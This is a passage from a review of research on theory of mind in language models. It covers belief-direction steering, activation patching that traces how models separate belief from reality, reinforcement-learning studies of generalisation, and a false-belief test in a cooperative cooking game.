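|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

A push towards "the character is wrong" should improve a model's accuracy when the character is wrong and lower it when the character is right, even if the model gets no better at telling the two cases apart. DeepSeek-7B's results fit that pattern fairly well, since its score for both versions hardly changed. Mistral-7B's score for both versions nearly doubled, so the push did more there than replace one kind of error with another.

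Pushing along the same direction also had some effect on other questions. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 30% to 40% when Zhu and colleagues asked what a mistaken character would do next. This suggests that the model uses related information to predict beliefs and actions.

### Following the information through the network

Later studies changed more specific parts of the calculation. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied three models with 14 billion to 405 billion weights. In their test stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

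The researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the model's activity at the end of the second prompt into the same position in the first. In the 70-billion-parameter model, copying from the late layers changed the answer from coffee to tea. Copying from the middle layers changed it to beer, which was wrong for both questions.

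This happens because the middle layers hold a reference to a position in the story instead of the drink itself. In the second story, this reference points to the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer. The model uses the reference to look up the drink only in later layers. Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback.

The model uses a similar process to track who can see whom. Some stories state that one character cannot observe the other's actions, so the right answer to a question about the other's drink is "unknown". When the researchers replaced the model's activity for that sentence with its activity for "can observe", leaving the story's text unchanged, the answer changed to the drink the character would have seen.

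*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used even simpler stories. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied who painted last, so a model could not succeed by repeating the latest colour. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to match in 99% of cases.

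The researchers also found that the model handles the colour and the choice between belief and reality separately. Suppose a story says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. The researchers took a small part of the model's activity from a question about a character's belief in another story, which had a different colour, and inserted it into a question about the real colour of Anna's cup. The answer changed from red to blue, not to the colour in the other story, so the inserted activity must have determined whether later layers used Anna's belief or the real colour.

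Removing this part had the opposite effect. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that adjusting certain attention heads in three small Pythia models improved their answers about beliefs by 3.5 to 15.3 percentage points, while hints in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that some attention heads in models that also process images distinguish a character's belief from the full facts.

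Language models can therefore hold usable information about what a character has seen and believes, which nobody has shown in the grid-world agents. But the stories state who saw what, whereas the Tartu agents had to work this out from positions and headings. A behaviour reader could also answer by finding "the colour used by the painter Carol saw", so the logical problem remains. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as a belief. Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of sentience or moral agency.

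### Familiar stories and altered ones

According to van Duijn and colleagues, the leading language models match people on many theory of mind tests, but small changes to a test can make them fail. Larger models generally do better. In Steele and colleagues' test with the two painters, three models with about three billion weights failed, while three with seven billion passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

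In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 an altered version of a standard test. In the standard version, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and someone who cannot see inside reads the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe it contained chocolate. Like the transparent barrier in the chimpanzee experiments, the transparent bag changes what someone can see while keeping the set-up familiar.

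Newer models are much more capable than GPT-3.5, but van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar problem in recent work. If a story resembles a classic false-belief test but the character knows the truth, a model may still answer as if the character were mistaken. They also cite a study by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues, which found that changes in wording that should not matter disturbed the models' internal representations of a character's belief more than their representations of the facts.

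A wrong answer can also understate what a model can do. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. A fair test therefore has to vary the wording without adding difficulty unrelated to beliefs.

### Can reward teach a language model theory of mind?

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on three sets of questions. HiToM contains template-generated stories in which characters move objects between places. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what the others say. ExploreToM contains program-generated stories designed to be difficult. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.1 for using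 the required format.

The researchers trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of the three sets, with 900 examples from each set. They also tested every version on OpenToM, a fourth set of stories, and on FANToM questions that ask for a list of the people who know something. None of the versions had trained on either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Untrained model, reasoning step by step | Versions trained on this kind of question | Other versions |
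|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 27.0 | 91.0–93.0 | 14.5–24.0 |
| HiToM | 44.4 | 71.7–82.9 | 37.1–42.5 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 79.0–85.1 | 54.4–59.5 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | – | 56.9–61.8 |
| FANToM lists | 43.0 | – | 40.9–45.9 |

Training greatly improved performance on the kinds of question used in training but had almost no effect on other kinds. The FANToM lists are especially informative because they use the same conversations as the training questions. A model that had learned to track who knew what should have been able to use this to make a list.

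The largest gain may also exaggerate what the model learned. FANToM's training questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%. The untrained model scored only 27%, which suggests that it tended to choose the wrong answer. Reversing that tendency would have raised its score considerably, even without better reasoning about what people knew.

HiToM includes questions about beliefs about beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks an object is, a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anne thinks it is, and so on. The table gives accuracy after training on questions of different orders.

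| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which should be hardest for a model that reasons through each layer of belief. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it exploited patterns in the templates that become more useful at higher orders. They do not identify those patterns, but without them it is hard to explain why training on fourth-order questions made the model much worse at first-order ones.

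Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained transformers from scratch only on first-order Sally-Anne questions. The networks answered 56% to 79% of second-order questions and 46% to 69% of third-order questions correctly, depending on how complicated the story was. Guessing among the three containers would be right 33% of the time. Unlike Sarangi and Salam's model, these networks did worse as the order increased.

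Guessing is a lenient standard, though. A network that ignored "Ben thinks" would answer a question about what Ben thinks Anne believes with what Anne actually believes, and would sometimes be right. Comparing the networks' scores with the score from this shortcut would better show how much they had learned about nested beliefs.

The two studies are also compatible. Wang and Wang's networks handled new questions about the kind of story they had trained on, and Sarangi and Salam's model handled fourth-order HiToM questions. The failures occurred when the stories or the form of the answer changed. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, report that the psychologist Geoff Bird regards generalisation across contexts as the core of theory of mind. By that standard, neither study shows that a network has acquired theory of mind.

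Standoff's networks also failed to generalise from familiar rivals to new ones, but the reasons may differ. Those networks started with random weights, while Sarangi and Salam's model had already learned from a lot of text. Sarangi and Salam's title is worded generally, but they trained only one model, on at most a few thousand examples. Larger models or more varied training might produce different results.

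### A false-belief test in a cooking game

Sarangi and Salam rewarded correct answers, whereas *ToM2Vec* trained a language model to predict another player's reasoning. Two copies of Qwen3-8B play together, and each writes out its reasoning before it acts. A program condenses one copy's reasoning into ten lists of numbers taken from that copy's internal activity. The other copy learns to produce similar lists from its own view of the game. After training, it produces these lists before it acts, without access to its partner's reasoning.

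In the Sally-Anne-style test with cupboards, one player puts away three ingredients and leaves, and then a second player moves them. The model has to predict where the first player will look for each ingredient and, in a separate question, say where the ingredients are now.

| Method | Where the first player will look | Where the ingredients are |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74% | 88% |
| Untrained model, told to consider its partner | 82% | 86% |
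| Untrained model, majority of three attempts | 88% | 94% |
| *ToM2Vec* | 88% | 88% |

The trained model predicted the first player's search better than the untrained one but was no better at keeping track of the ingredients. This suggests it got better at accounting for what the player had missed. However, the untrained model did just as well when it reasoned three times and took the most common answer, so it could already solve many of these problems, and some of its errors must have come from unreliable reasoning. There were also only 50 trials, so the 14-point improvement amounts to seven more correct answers.

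Other tests give clearer evidence that the lists contain information about the partner. For example, the researchers moved the partner step by step towards either the onions or the dishes. The model gave a higher probability to reasoning about fetching a dish as the partner approached the dishes, and a lower one as the partner approached the onions. This shows that the model can infer a goal from movement, but doing so does not require it to track false beliefs.

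The trained model also scored better in the ordinary cooking game, averaging 106.7 points compared with 94.7. The benefit there may also have come mainly from anticipating what the partner was about to do, since the model receives a map of the whole kitchen. Unlike the Tartu agent, it learned from its partner's reasoning, which gives much more direct information about another mind than a reward for taking food does.

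### From answering questions to acting

In most of these tests, the model is asked directly what someone believes or will do, whereas the chimpanzees had to take account of what the dominant chimpanzee knew without being prompted.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that make correct predictions about others but do not use those predictions in their own behaviour. A model that behaves as if it had made no such prediction may be unable to make one, may make one only when prompted, or may represent the other player's belief without using it to choose an action. Asking a model to predict the other player's move before making its own can improve its play, which suggests that some models can make these predictions but do not do so unprompted.

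Editing a belief while a model plays a game would help separate these explanations. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest Hanabi for this and say they know of no such experiment. Competitive feeding would also be suitable, because the model would only have to choose a box.

Suppose a wall blocks the rival's view while the large treat moves from box 3 to box 1, and the small treat is in box 4. The rival will go to box 3, so the model should choose box 1. Researchers could then replace the model's activity for the sentence about the wall with its activity for a sentence saying the rival has a clear view. A model that uses this information to predict the rival's choice should now predict box 1 and switch to the small treat in box 4. If the model answers correctly when asked what the rival believes but does not switch boxes after the edit, its choice does not depend on the information the researchers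 changed.
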